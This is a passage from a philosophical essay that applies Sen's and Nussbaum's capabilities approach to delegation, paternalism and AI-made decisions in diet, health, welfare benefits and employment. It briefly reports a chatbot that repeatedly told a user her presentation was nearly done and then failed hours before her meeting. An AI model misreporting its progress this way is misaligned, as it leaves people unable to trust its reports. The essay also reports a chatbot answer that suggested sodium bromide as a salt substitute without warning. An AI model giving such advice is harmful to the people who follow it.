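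Jansson is right that Sen gives critical discussion an authority that he doesn't give to a priest or a grandmother. But Sen needs this authority only for public questions, such as what the state should guarantee. He can require the Catholic who follows her Church to give reasons when she proposes a law, without saying that she would live better if she questioned her faith. Sen may not always keep to this limit, since examining one's own values seems to be much of the point of the dialogues he describes. Jansson thinks Sen could admit to the ideal without making his theory less appealing, which is probably true for readers who share the ideal.

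### Crocker's menu and Claassen's agency

Crocker takes Sen's side but still sees a use for philosophers' lists, which he thinks should be menus for citizens to discuss or proposals they may reject. He complains that Nussbaum says little about how her list would get into a constitution. He wants citizens or their representatives to debate and ratify the constitution, and wants it in turn to create more places where people can deliberate.

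One of Crocker's examples is the Huaorani, a small people in the Ecuadorian Amazon who have faced oil companies, settlers and damage to the forest. In one village, they kept much of their traditional way of life but adopted some modern tools, of which they especially valued literacy. Crocker sees this as a people using its agency by deciding together what to keep and what to change. Literacy is also on Nussbaum's list, so her method and theirs lead to the same capability here, but for Crocker it still matters that the Huaorani chose it.

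The danger is that a majority will choose badly and a minority will suffer for it. Crocker answers that good deliberation tends to take account of minorities, and that more democracy is the way to correct its failures. This does little to help people who have just lost the right to speak. But he also wants constitutional protection for the most basic capabilities, which makes him closer to Nussbaum than his warnings about philosopher kings suggest.

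Crocker differs from Nussbaum more over trade-offs. When a community can't have as much security and as much civil liberty as it wants, he would let it deliberate and give priority to one. He calls this a less tragic solution than Nussbaum's. Deliberation may well be the best way to decide, but it doesn't remove the loss. If the police hold a man for a year without trial, he has still lost his liberty, however carefully his neighbors discussed the law.

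In *Making Capability Lists*, the political philosopher Rutger Claassen (2011) defends philosophical lists. He argues that Sen's position needs at least some philosophy, including a theory of democracy, to explain why and how people should deliberate. He also denies that a philosopher who writes a list bypasses the democratic process. This seems right, since a philosopher has no power to enact anything and citizens can, and usually do, ignore the list. Claassen even holds that the philosophical position is more respectful of democracy than the democratic one. Ironically, he notes, philosophers who connect their lists to real public debates to guard against error may be more likely to be accused of meddling in politics.

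*Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) replies that Claassen's side overestimates how much theory people need to select capabilities. It recommends looking for ways philosophy can strengthen democratic selection. In practice, this might come close to Crocker's menu.

Claassen has also proposed his own list, which he derives from a single idea. In *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017), the basic capabilities are those that people need to move freely and autonomously between social practices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Capabilities in a Just Society*, a review of his later book, explains that this "navigational agency" includes being able to leave a practice or having a fair chance to reform it. For example, a woman raised in a strict religious community should be able to leave it, or to stay and argue for change. Either choice requires some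 civil liberties and enough to live on. Claassen therefore requires three sets of capabilities, for empowerment in civil society, a decent level of subsistence, and participation in democratic decisions.

These are quite similar to the capabilities that Sen's public reasoning presupposes. Claassen arrives at them by asking what a person needs in order to choose among practices, and Sen's critics by asking what citizens need in order to argue about values. This agreement gives some support to treating education, subsistence, free speech and political participation as the least controversial part of any list.

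Claassen still has to explain why people are entitled to the conditions of agency. Claassen and Düwell (2013), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory. Comparing Nussbaum and Gewirth*, look for an answer in Alan Gewirth's work. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value what she needs in order to act, must therefore claim a right to it, and, to be consistent, must grant every other agent the same right. If this argument works, it gives a list a firmer basis than intuitions about dignity do. But many philosophers doubt the step from valuing something to claiming a right to it, because a person can need something badly without thinking that others owe it to her.

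A list with one foundation may also leave out too much. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* objects that Claassen gives up much of the capabilities approach's appeal. Play and contact with nature, for instance, don't obviously help anyone move between social practices. A harder problem is that some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to choose among practices. Nussbaum can include them more easily because she bases their claims on the dignity of human beings as needy animals, which doesn't depend on being able to choose.

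## Whether people must decide for themselves

Sen and Nussbaum both want people to be free to choose how they live. But choosing takes time and knowledge, and people leave many decisions about their lives to doctors, priests, spouses and officials. They may lose nothing by doing so. Sometimes, though, others decide for them without asking, and that can be an injustice even if they get exactly what they wanted.

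### Natasha's evening out

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen describes a woman called Natasha who decides to go out for the evening. Going out is safe, and she has thought critically about it and considers it the ideal thing to do. Some "authoritarian guardians of society" then decide that it would be unseemly and force her to stay indoors.

In a second version, the guardians order Natasha to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom, because obeying an order to go out is different from choosing to. Sen says they have violated the process aspect of freedom, which concerns whether the person makes the choice herself and whether the procedure is fair. The opportunity aspect concerns what she is able to achieve. The guardians reduce it much more if they keep her at home and make her polish other people's shoes, since she then loses the evening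 she wanted as well as the choice.

The idea of a capability may explain part of what is wrong with ordering Natasha out, since after the order she can no longer stay at home. Sen concedes that a plausible account of opportunity can include having options, so the order may reduce her opportunities too. But if a burst pipe flooded her flat and she had to go out, she would lose the same option without anybody pushing her around. What she can and can't do that evening would be the same in both cases, so the extra wrong in the guardians' order must lie in the process.

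Sen uses an example from medical care to argue that capabilities can't cover process. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care. Suppose, with invented figures, that women in some country live to 84 on average and men to 80, and that moving some of the doctors' time from women to men would bring both to 82. A government that cared only about making people equally capable of living long would have a reason to do this. Sen thinks it would clearly be unfair to give women less care than men for the same illness. Capabilities measure how well off each person is, which leaves out whether the procedure was fair.

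This is a good argument against a theory that aims only at equal capabilities, but Nussbaum's theory doesn't do that. She wants everyone to live a life of normal length, not an equally long one, and the capability of affiliation on her list rules out discrimination by sex. She tends to write fair procedures into the capabilities. The tenth, for example, protects people from "unwarranted" searches, and whether a search is warranted depends on how the police came to make it rather than on what they find.

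Sen could reply that this view still relies on fairness but calls it something else. If a court sentences a woman without a proper trial, it infringes her rights even if a fair trial would have ended in the same sentence. It is much more natural to call this an unfair process than a lost opportunity. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since both would condemn the court.

Capabilities therefore make up only part of Sen's view of justice. He would use them instead of Rawls's list of goods to judge how advantages are distributed, but he keeps Rawls's demands for liberty and for open access to positions as separate requirements. He says that people who credit him with a "capability-based theory of justice" are naming the whole after one main part, like someone who says "England" and means Britain.

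Baujard and Gilardone (2015) go further in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, arguing that a theory that simply added up people's capabilities would keep the structure of the welfare economics Sen criticized and only replace utility with capabilities. In their view, his idea of justice requires people to take part in deciding what should count in judging a society, and how it should count. If they are right, a well-meaning planner who expanded everyone's capabilities according to his own formula would still leave out the participation that Sen considers essential.

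### Agency and well-being

Sen also distinguishes two kinds of goal that a person may be free to pursue. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen looks at people both as having well-being and as agents, and holds that neither perspective can subsume the other. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve one's own well-being. Agency freedom is the freedom to achieve whatever goals one values, including goals that don't benefit oneself. A nurse who is allowed to volunteer in an epidemic has more agency freedom than one whose government forbids it, even though volunteering may ruin her health.

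Nussbaum does not use the distinction between agency and well-being, for two reasons that Keleher (2014) sets out in *Sen and Nussbaum*. Nussbaum thinks the distinction between capabilities and functionings makes this one unnecessary, since having a capability already means being free to choose something and achieve it. She also fears that the word "well-being" will remind readers of utilitarianism and make them think of passive contentment, as if only agency involved activity.

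Keleher isn't convinced by the worry about the word, because philosophy and economics are full of technical terms that need explaining. But she thinks Nussbaum's simpler scheme has enough room for agency. This seems right, provided the capabilities include being able to act for other people's sake. Nussbaum can say that the nurse uses one capability and puts another at risk, but Sen's terms make it easier to see that the nurse is giving up something of her own for a goal that isn't about her.

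Sen (2009) still distinguishes agency freedom from well-being freedom in *The Idea of Justice*, in the chapter on happiness, well-being and capabilities. Nussbaum is therefore mistaken when she says in *Creating Capabilities* that he dropped the distinction in his most recent work.

### Cake, wills and the post

If freedom matters as much as Sen says, people might seem to do well only when they run everything themselves. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Sen gave freedom and activity too large a place in well-being. He accused Sen of having an "athletic" image of the person, in which even people who are comfortably off are faring well only if they got there by active choice and effort, and not because someone looked after them. Pettit (2001) agrees that the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate.

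This doesn't seem accurate, judging by what Sen wrote about control in 1992. In passages that Keleher quotes, Sen distinguishes control from "effective freedom". A person has control when she operates the levers herself. She has effective freedom when other people operate them as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it.

In Keleher's example, Alex wants chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one because Alex would choose it, so Alex has effective freedom without having done anything. If Bailey meant to bake something else and used the wrong mix, Alex gets the cake by luck. If Bailey makes tiramisu, wrongly guessing that Alex would prefer it, Alex may enjoy it even more than cake, but Bailey has improved Alex's well-being and not Alex's agency. Wills work in a similar way. When a family buries a man in the family plot because he asked for it, his wishes still have an effect even though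 he can no longer act on them himself.

Sen counts it as a success for a person's agency when her goals come about, whether or not she had any part in it. Keleher objects that if Alex wants a cake and Bailey bakes one by mistake, the cake doesn't reflect any power of Alex's. She is surely right, since otherwise we would have to call very lucky people very powerful.

Her political example shows why the reason for a decision matters. One representative works for peace abroad because her voters want it, and another does so because she owns shares in a petroleum company that would profit. Both may give their voters the same peace, but if the company later stood to gain from war, the second representative would have no reason to keep doing what her voters wanted.

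More control isn't always better, either. Keleher can send a letter across the world without deciding which truck collects it or which airport it passes through, and she wouldn't want to decide. People who post a letter give up control over its route and get more of what they want. Sen warned that having to make many trivial choices can deprive people of the option of "leading a peaceful and unbothered life".

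Effective freedom can't be all that matters when one person decides for another, though. Suppose the guardians know that Natasha would like to go out, and order her out for exactly that reason. She has effective freedom by Sen's definition, because they are acting in line with what she would choose, and for that reason. But by his argument about Natasha, they have violated her process freedom. By contrast, a friend who books her a table at a restaurant because she asked him to is acting on a decision she gave him and can take back. Sen's two examples together suggest that delegation respects a person's freedom when she has handed the decision over herself, can take it back, and the other person follows her wishes.

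Keleher also describes a woman who has a comfortable home and is well fed and well dressed, but can't decide what to wear or invite anyone for a meal. If her husband dies, she may lose all of this. Even if he always bought the clothes she liked, she would depend on him to keep doing so, much as Vasanti depended on her brothers while she owed them money. She never handed these decisions over and has no way of getting them back.

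Effective freedom is also less useful for large decisions than for small ones. Bailey can bake the right cake because Alex already prefers a certain kind. But a woman who wonders whether to have children may not know what she would choose until she has thought about it for a year, and anyone who decided for her before then would have no wish of hers to follow. Practical reason includes forming one's aims, which has to happen before a helper can carry them out.

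### A life under obedience

Nussbaum wants governments to give people options and let them decide whether to use them. Sen similarly says that the strong argument for leaving an immigrant free to keep her ancestral way of life does not show that she should keep it whether or not she wants to.

Under this rule, a just society can contain people who let others make nearly all their decisions. A woman may enter a convent and let her superiors decide where she lives, what work she does and when she speaks. She used her practical reason when she decided to enter. As long as she can reconsider, she still has the capability, however rarely she uses it.

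Whether a nun could reconsider her choice depends on more than the law. If she left school at eleven and has never met anyone who lives differently, she may have been unable to judge what she was giving up. If she took a vow of poverty and leaves after thirty years, she will have no savings and no recent experience of paid work. A government that wants her to be truly able to leave would have to make sure she can find a home and an income outside, just as it would for a woman who leaves her husband. Asking this of the government does not imply criticism of the convent, which may be glad to let her go.

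Nussbaum says that aiming at capabilities avoids paternalism only "to some extent". Many women throughout history haven't wanted some of the things on her list. The list also doesn't describe how people think, because its notion of practical reason stresses critical reflection. A nun, for example, may examine her conscience every night without ever asking whether she ought to obey. By Nussbaum's standard she is leaving part of a capability unused, though she is free to do so.

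Nussbaum limits what people may give up. Governments must treat everyone with respect, even citizens who would sell their claim to it for a penny. They may require children to go to school, and Nussbaum considers destroying a child's capabilities so grave that nobody should be free to do it. A mother may therefore enter a convent herself, but she may not raise her daughter to be unfit for any other life.

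Slavery is another limit. Nussbaum says that virtually everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit it, even if a majority favored it and the slave had agreed to it by contract. She mentions this alongside the rule about respect, so her reason is presumably that owning people is incompatible with their dignity. The idea of an option suggests a further reason. A person who agrees to become a slave gives up all her later choices, whereas the nun can still change her mind. The same objection would apply to a convent that did not let its nuns leave, even if they had all entered gladly.

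Nussbaum is less definite about other choices that can destroy capabilities, such as selling an organ, using hard drugs or playing dangerous sports. She notes that the law in these areas doesn't always make sense, since alcohol was legal when she wrote and marijuana mostly wasn't. She finds reasonable safety rules plausible unless losing an option would make people's lives incompatible with human dignity. Having to wear boxing gloves is unlikely to do that. She leaves most such cases to ordinary politics, so she doesn't think respect for choice protects every choice.

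### Making people healthy

The philosopher Richard Arneson would go beyond safety rules. Nussbaum reports that he thinks the government should use its power to make people adopt healthy lifestyles. The government would then promote a functioning as well as a capability. Nussbaum and Sen both reject this because they value choice.

One can defend policies like Arneson's without denying that choice matters. A man who smokes from the age of twenty may be too ill at fifty-five to work, travel or play with his grandchildren. If the government had stopped him, he would have had fewer options at twenty and many more later. Someone who cares about the man's capabilities over his whole life might think the later options worth the earlier loss.

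Nussbaum accepts reasoning of this kind when she supports compulsory schooling for children. Claassen, who derived his list from the idea of agency, calls it "capability paternalism" when a theory of capabilities leads governments to promote functionings. He argues that exceptions like Nussbaum's may become so common that they are no longer exceptions. The smoker's case shows how this could happen, because almost any functioning that keeps a person healthy, informed or solvent can protect a capability he will want later.

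The smoker still differs from a schoolchild because he can weigh the damage to his lungs against the pleasure of smoking, while a child of six can't yet weigh the value of reading against an afternoon in the park. If the government overrules him to protect what he will be able to do at fifty-five, it disregards the planning he can do now. Nussbaum's objection to feeding adults as if they were infants also applies to treating them like infants in order to cure their habits.

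The difference is smaller if the man has tried to stop five times and failed. His own plan is to be a non-smoker, and a clinic that helps him, or a rule that keeps cigarettes out of his office, would support that plan. Arneson is more convincing about people like him than about someone who knows the risks and would rather smoke. Many health policies also don't force anyone to do anything. A tax on cigarettes, for example, makes smoking more expensive but still possible, so it falls somewhere between promoting a capability and promoting a functioning.

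### Voting for someone else

Nussbaum allows surrogates to act for people who can't make certain decisions at all, and even to vote on their behalf. She extends this to everyone who has human parents and is capable of some active striving, which excludes people in a permanent vegetative state and those born without most of the brain.

How a surrogate should vote depends on whether the person was ever able to form political opinions. If a man with advanced dementia argued about politics all his life, his daughter can vote as he would have voted, which gives him something like the effective freedom of a person whose family carries out his wishes. If a woman has never been able to form a political opinion, her surrogate can only consider her interests, since there may be no fact about how she would vote. Her vote could still be worth having, because politicians who need votes have some reason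 to care about people in her position.

Nussbaum's argument for letting a friend vote on someone's behalf begins from that person's inability to develop "sufficient choice capability" of her own, which the surrogate supplies. It therefore doesn't justify choosing for a capable adult who chooses badly, even if the friend is well informed. She may ask a friend to pick her pension fund and may later stop asking. If he picks one without being asked because she is bad with figures, he is more like Natasha's guardians than like a surrogate, even if he picks well.

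Nussbaum asks whether a person can choose well enough, so people are not unable to choose merely because somebody else would choose better. Almost everyone would choose a worse pension than an actuary and a worse diet than a dietitian. If that were enough to justify a surrogate, nearly all adults would need surrogates. An adult may be well above the level Nussbaum requires and still make many mistakes.

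Giving away one's vote raises a further problem, even if everyone consents. If a thousand people gave their ballots to one neighbor, he would have a thousand times the influence of anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the equal political standing that Nussbaum demands. A capable voter may still vote exactly as her union or her sister recommends, since she casts the ballot herself and could ignore the advice. A surrogate who votes for one disabled woman gives her the same single vote as everyone else. So Nussbaum's support for surrogates is no reason to let capable citizens give away their votes, and if anything her concern for equality is a reason to forbid it.

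### Options that fade

Leaving an option unused does little harm if the option is still there when one wants it. A man who fasts for his religion can eat again tomorrow. Abilities are less reliable because they can fade without practice. Nussbaum warns that people may lose an internal capability if they have no opportunity to use it, but they would presumably also lose it if they had the opportunity and just didn't bother.

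Suppose a woman who is good with money lets her husband do the accounts for forty years because they bore her. She could have taken over in any of those years. When he dies, she has a bank account and full legal rights, but she no longer knows how to use them. Nobody has wronged her, and her decision each year was reasonable. Yet she has lost the combined capability to manage her money, because that requires the internal capability as well as the external conditions.

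Nussbaum says that bad conditions can "cut deeper" when they stunt internal capabilities than when they only stop people from using them. When a government lifts a ban on political speech, everyone who can still argue well immediately regains the combined capability. People who have forgotten how to argue well, or never learned, still have to develop the internal capability.

If people can lose an option by not using it, a government that cares about options has some reason to care whether people use them. This complicates the rule that governments should secure options and ignore their use. It doesn't mean that a government should make wives practice bookkeeping, since the widow can take a course or pay an accountant, and losing many abilities does little harm. Offering adult classes would be a milder step that leaves the choice with her.

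People now leave small judgments to chatbots many times a day, and some wonder how this affects their abilities. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, the researchers had them keep diaries, interviewed them, watched them at home and at work, and later interviewed them again. They wanted to know how the participants thought months of use had affected their agency, meaning their ability to shape the world around them.

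Participants most often reported gains, such as doing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, understanding their feelings better or getting on better with other people. Fewer felt more able to deal with institutions. One who did was Koh (all names are pseudonyms), a parent in Singapore with an autistic son. He had known nothing about support services and hadn't known what to ask. After using a chatbot, he felt able to judge whether the clinicians were worth listening to. If he was right, relying on AI had given him an internal capability that he could take into the consulting room.

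Many of the same people also feared that they were losing abilities. Travis, an American who used AI to help him analyze data at work, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. He made himself do it in his head because he worried about "getting dumb" and thought of intelligence as being able to navigate the world. Valerie, in Singapore, used the time AI saved her for two-hour lunches with colleagues. She worried that AI might become "too convenient" and make it harder to improve herself, but neither she nor Travis planned to use it less.

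Participants who felt they had gained agency also tended to keep using AI after it made serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to create a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to create the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80.

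These interviews are good evidence of how people feel about relying on AI but weak evidence of how it affects them, because nobody tested Travis's arithmetic or Koh's judgment of clinicians. Sen uses the example of a poor, overworked man who has learned to be content to warn against measuring people's lives by their satisfaction. Feeling capable can mislead in the same way, and so can fearing that one is becoming stupid. Beacock and colleagues caution that an immediate boost to perceived agency may not last or lead to any material change.

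The sample is also skewed. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, recruited people who had already made AI a large part of their lives, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. Participants with the least stable lives tended to use chatbots for the most sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. They may really have gained the most, since they had so little other help, but they would also be in the most trouble if the gains turned out to be imaginary.

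To find out whether people lose skill or judgment by using AI, researchers would have to test them without it before and after some months of use, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. Ideally, the researchers would assign people to the two groups at random. The choice of which ability to test would also matter, because someone might get worse at drafting letters but better at spotting a weak argument, and the second ability is more important for practical reason.

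Even a clear loss of skill wouldn't always be a loss of capability. A combined capability includes external conditions, so people who can read only with glasses can still read. If a man can no longer add without a calculator but always has one, he can still check his bill. He is less secure than before, because he depends on having a working calculator. How much that matters depends on what he needs it for.

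The ability to judge advice is harder to replace in this way. A woman who can't do her own accounts can hire an accountant, and if she has some sense of what good accounts look like, she can tell when to dismiss him. If she has lost that sense, she could ask a second accountant about the first, but she would have no better way of judging the second. She would no longer know when to start making her own decisions again, even though she would still be free to do so.

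## Which decisions AI may take over on Nussbaum's view

Nussbaum has apparently never said which decisions AI may take over. Coloma (2026), in *Library of Congress awards John W. Kluge Prize to Martha C. Nussbaum*, lists the subjects of her work, from ancient philosophy and the emotions to animal rights and opera, and AI isn't among them. You On AI's *Martha Nussbaum — On AI* is a machine's simulation of her thought, which she neither wrote nor endorsed, so others have had to work out what her list implies.

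### Nussbaum's list as a standard for AI

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose that AI ethics should study how AI tools affect the ten central capabilities. They are writing for developers, about choices that the law leaves open. Developers told to respect autonomy or justice often don't know what to look for in a dataset. Ratti and Graves think developers get more definite guidance from conversion factors, which are the circumstances people need before a tool can expand their capabilities. Developers should find out what those circumstances are, and then check how the design deals with people who lack them.

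Ratti and Graves's main example is an American algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from how much had been spent on their care. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. They explain that spending indicates illness only among people who can get health care, so the tool worked best for those who already had access.

They suggest a four-step audit inside the company. The developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages relevant to users' circumstances. An ethicist or social scientist then analyzes these passages and discusses possible changes with the developers. This seems a good way to find out whom a tool serves less well. But it doesn't settle which decisions people should keep, since a tool could serve everyone equally well while deciding everything for them.

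*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) connects automated decisions to two items on Nussbaum's list. Opaque decisions can inhibit practical reason. If a bank won't tell a woman why it refused her a loan, for example, she will have trouble planning her next application. If she has no way to contest the refusal, this may inhibit her control over her environment.

The point about practical reason is the more convincing of the two, as a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2025 shows. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't count as one. She couldn't have learned from a formula what she could do differently.

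Contesting decisions is more loosely linked to control over one's environment, Nussbaum's tenth capability. That capability doesn't obviously include a right to dispute a phone company's decision, but the link is stronger when the decision comes from a public authority or an employer.

Lundgard also outlines how the people affected by a system could choose the relevant capabilities themselves. Users of a hiring platform, including blind applicants whose screen readers can't handle its tests, might decide that everyone should be able to reach a human hiring agent. The outline allows averaging the scores for different capabilities. Nussbaum would reject this, because a high score for convenience could then hide that some applicants can't complete the test.

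### London and Heidari's model

The most precise use of the list so far is the mathematical model in *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which starts from Sen's account of how people turn resources into functionings. A person has resources x and personal characteristics c, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and lives under social conditions s. She chooses a way of using her resources, f, and gets a bundle of functionings b = f(x; s, c). Her freedom is the set of all bundles she could get this way.

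Each bundle gives her some level of access to each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, which the model can represent as ten numbers. Another ten numbers give the minimum she is owed for each capability. The bundles that meet all ten minimums are her "real freedom". A separate set of numbers records how well each bundle serves her own considered goals, not her passing desires.

London and Heidari then set two conditions that any permissible interaction with an AI system must meet:

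1. The person must still have at least one bundle that meets all ten minimums.
2. For each of her best bundles, she must still have one that is at least as good for every one of her goals. (A bundle is among her best if no other is better for one goal and at least as good for the rest.)

Suppose an older woman whose main goals are painting and seeing her family can live in three ways. The scores are invented. The minimum for each capability is 5, and the eight capabilities not shown are all above it.

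| Way of life | Bodily health | Practical reason | Painting | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

A and B are her best ways of life, because C is worse than either for both painting and family. Suppose her son installs a care system that lets her go out only at fixed times, which leaves her with only C. The system passes the first condition, because C still meets every minimum. It fails the second, because it rules out A and B. If it ruled out only C, it would pass both conditions.

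The second condition is therefore a useful addition to Nussbaum's threshold, which by itself would allow the son to do a good deal of damage. But the model has several gaps, some of which London and Heidari point out. It describes a competent adult at a single moment, with fixed goals. It also doesn't rank the claims of different people. Taken literally, the second condition would forbid a benefits office to stop a payment it had made by mistake, because the recipient would then have worse options. Explaining why the office may stop the payment requires an account of what the recipient is entitled to and what others are owed.

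Their minimums also vary with a person's characteristics, so that a profoundly disabled person can have a lower one, which Nussbaum refuses to allow.

The model's largest gap on the question of which decisions to hand over is that it covers what happens to a person's options but gives little guidance on who should decide. If a manager and a computer program would assign a worker the same shifts, her options are the same either way. Who decides could still matter through affiliation, since London and Heidari include being treated as a moral equal in that minimum, but they don't say how a decision by a machine would affect her score.

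### A test in five questions

None of these works provides a rule for choosing which decisions people should keep. The following test is an inference from Nussbaum's principles, which neither she nor these writers have proposed:

1. Does the decision fall within a central capability? If it doesn't, as with the order of songs at a party, her theory leaves the matter to personal taste and ordinary politics.
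2. Can the person still plan, refuse and revise? This comes from the claim that practical reason pervades the other capabilities.
3. Is that option secure? She should be able to count on it next year, even if the company changes its terms.
4. Does the area require equality? In matters that affect people's standing as citizens, Nussbaum thinks having enough means having as much as others.
5. Does the handover remove recognition by other people? This comes from affiliation, her other organizing capability.

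A bad answer to one of the last four questions is a reason to change the arrangement. If no change would solve the problem, people should keep making the decision themselves.

The second question has to mean different things in different cases. A man who lets an app plan his dinners has delegated his own decision and can take it back. A worker whose employer lets a program dismiss her didn't delegate that decision, and she couldn't have vetoed a manager's decision to dismiss her either. For her, being able to refuse and revise can only mean that she can learn the reasons, give her side and reach somebody with the power to change the result.

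Such a test would count as "ethics and AI" in Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025). This kind of work compares what a system does with people's existing commitments and pays little attention to how the system works inside. His examples include an argument that automated decisions violate duties of consideration and another that people have a right to an explanation. The first is close to the question about recognition, and the second to the question about planning.

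### A diet or a course of treatment

Diet and medical treatment are matters of bodily health, which is a central capability, but a competent adult may still leave decisions about them to AI. She can ignore a meal plan, ask for another or go back to choosing her own meals, and nobody's equal standing suffers if she keeps following the plan.

Letting AI do the planning can even protect a person's independence. London and Heidari imagine an older adult in cognitive decline who has trouble planning meals and keeps buying the same items twice. A system that plans within her budget, keeps track of her groceries and helps her cook could let her go on living in her own home. Although she would make fewer decisions about food, she would have more say in her life as a whole. But she would depend on the system, and London and Heidari warn that this would make any fault in it serious. For her option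 of living at home to be secure, she might need someone who would notice if the plans stopped making sense.

A freely chosen plan can be a bad one. In August 2025, doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, the answer included bromide as a substitute for chloride and gave no specific health warning.

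He could have refused the bromide at any time, but he didn't know he had a reason to. Planning one's diet requires knowing roughly what the food will do, and a man who unknowingly eats poison isn't exercising practical reason about his health. So we should read the second question fairly strictly, counting a person as able to refuse only if she can find out what she would be refusing. This is a reason to make the system safer and its warnings clearer, but not to stop adults from asking.

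Whether AI may take over a decision depends on who installs the system. London and Heidari describe a person who buys a monitoring device for a relative out of concern for her safety, although she cares more about her privacy. They call this unjustified paternalism. The same device would be acceptable if she had asked for it and could turn it off.

AI can also be used to decide who gets care. Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to pick the patients who would benefit most. If the developers assume that everyone owns a freezer and a microwave, they may send frozen meals to homeless people. If they use only the cleanest medical records, they may leave out patients from poor areas, whose scanned paper records are full of gaps. A patient who was never selected has nothing to refuse, and may not even know the program exists. She needs some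 way to apply and to have a person look at her case.

The law in this area is mostly consistent with the test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the patient's free and informed consent to medical treatment, so an AI system can recommend a treatment but can't impose it. Since January 2025, California health insurers may use AI to process requests, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

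### A claim for welfare benefits

Welfare benefits aren't on Nussbaum's list, but food and shelter are, and many claimants use their benefits to pay for both. A program that approves a claim in minutes helps the claimant. The difficulties arise when an agency uses the program to refuse claims or demand repayment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is a well-known example. The government took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman had no work and claimed benefits for the first half of a year, then earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the second half. Her yearly income of 26,000 dollars averaged 1,000 a fortnight, so the government would treat her as if she had earned that much while she was on benefits and send her a bill.

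People who received such bills had to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips several years old. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million Australian dollars in compensation. The scheme failed the test's second question because many people had no real opportunity to object, even though they formally could. It also threatened the security of everyone who had ever claimed, since a bill could arrive years after they had spent the money.

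Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, so anyone could work through the averaging on paper and see what was wrong with it. A modern AI system would probably calculate better, but its mistakes could be harder for a claimant to discover.

Two sets of EU rules apply to such decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Under the other two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to weaken the rule slightly, so that an automated decision could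 count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A human overseer must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't depend on that timetable, and it also covers automated systems too simple to count as AI.

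Even an accurate program can refuse someone who ought to be paid. A program that perfectly applied South Carolina's rule about suitable work would have refused Adell Sherbert, who wouldn't work on Saturdays. She needed someone who could hear why the rule was unjust in her case and had the authority to act on it. Having a human in the process would not have been enough, because the official who first handled her claim lacked that authority and it took the Supreme Court to correct the decision.

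The need for recognition isn't always a reason to prefer human officials either. A claimant may have to describe her debts, her illness and her love life to a stranger who plainly thinks she is lazy. Nussbaum's account of affiliation includes freedom from humiliation, and some people would reasonably prefer to fill in a form. On her view, then, AI may approve claims, but a refusal should come with reasons and a real chance to be heard by someone who can reverse it.

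### Shifts and dismissal

Nussbaum places work under the tenth capability, control over one's environment, and a scheduling program can support workers' practical reason or undermine it. Suppose two warehouses use the same software. In one, workers enter the days they can't work, see their shifts three weeks ahead and swap them freely. In the other, the program changes the shifts every morning to match the orders, and a father finds out at seven whether he needs a babysitter at eight. Only the second arrangement undermines workers' practical reason, and it would do so just as much if a foreman drew up the schedule by hand.

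Handing the schedule to a program may still make things worse in one respect, because the father could tell a foreman that his daughter was ill. With the software, he needs either a button for reporting this or a manager who is allowed to overrule the schedule.

Dismissal raises the question of recognition more sharply, because the firm is telling someone it no longer wants her. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, and so treated the decisions as automated under Article 22.

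This seems the right way to apply Nussbaum's principles too. An employee who clicks "confirm" on two hundred dismissals a day hasn't considered any of the people being dismissed. A manager who has read the file, listened to the driver and could decide otherwise has treated him as someone whose account of events matters, even if she then dismisses him. Nussbaum's clause on work refers to mutual recognition with other workers, which may not include managers, but the capability of affiliation covers everyone.

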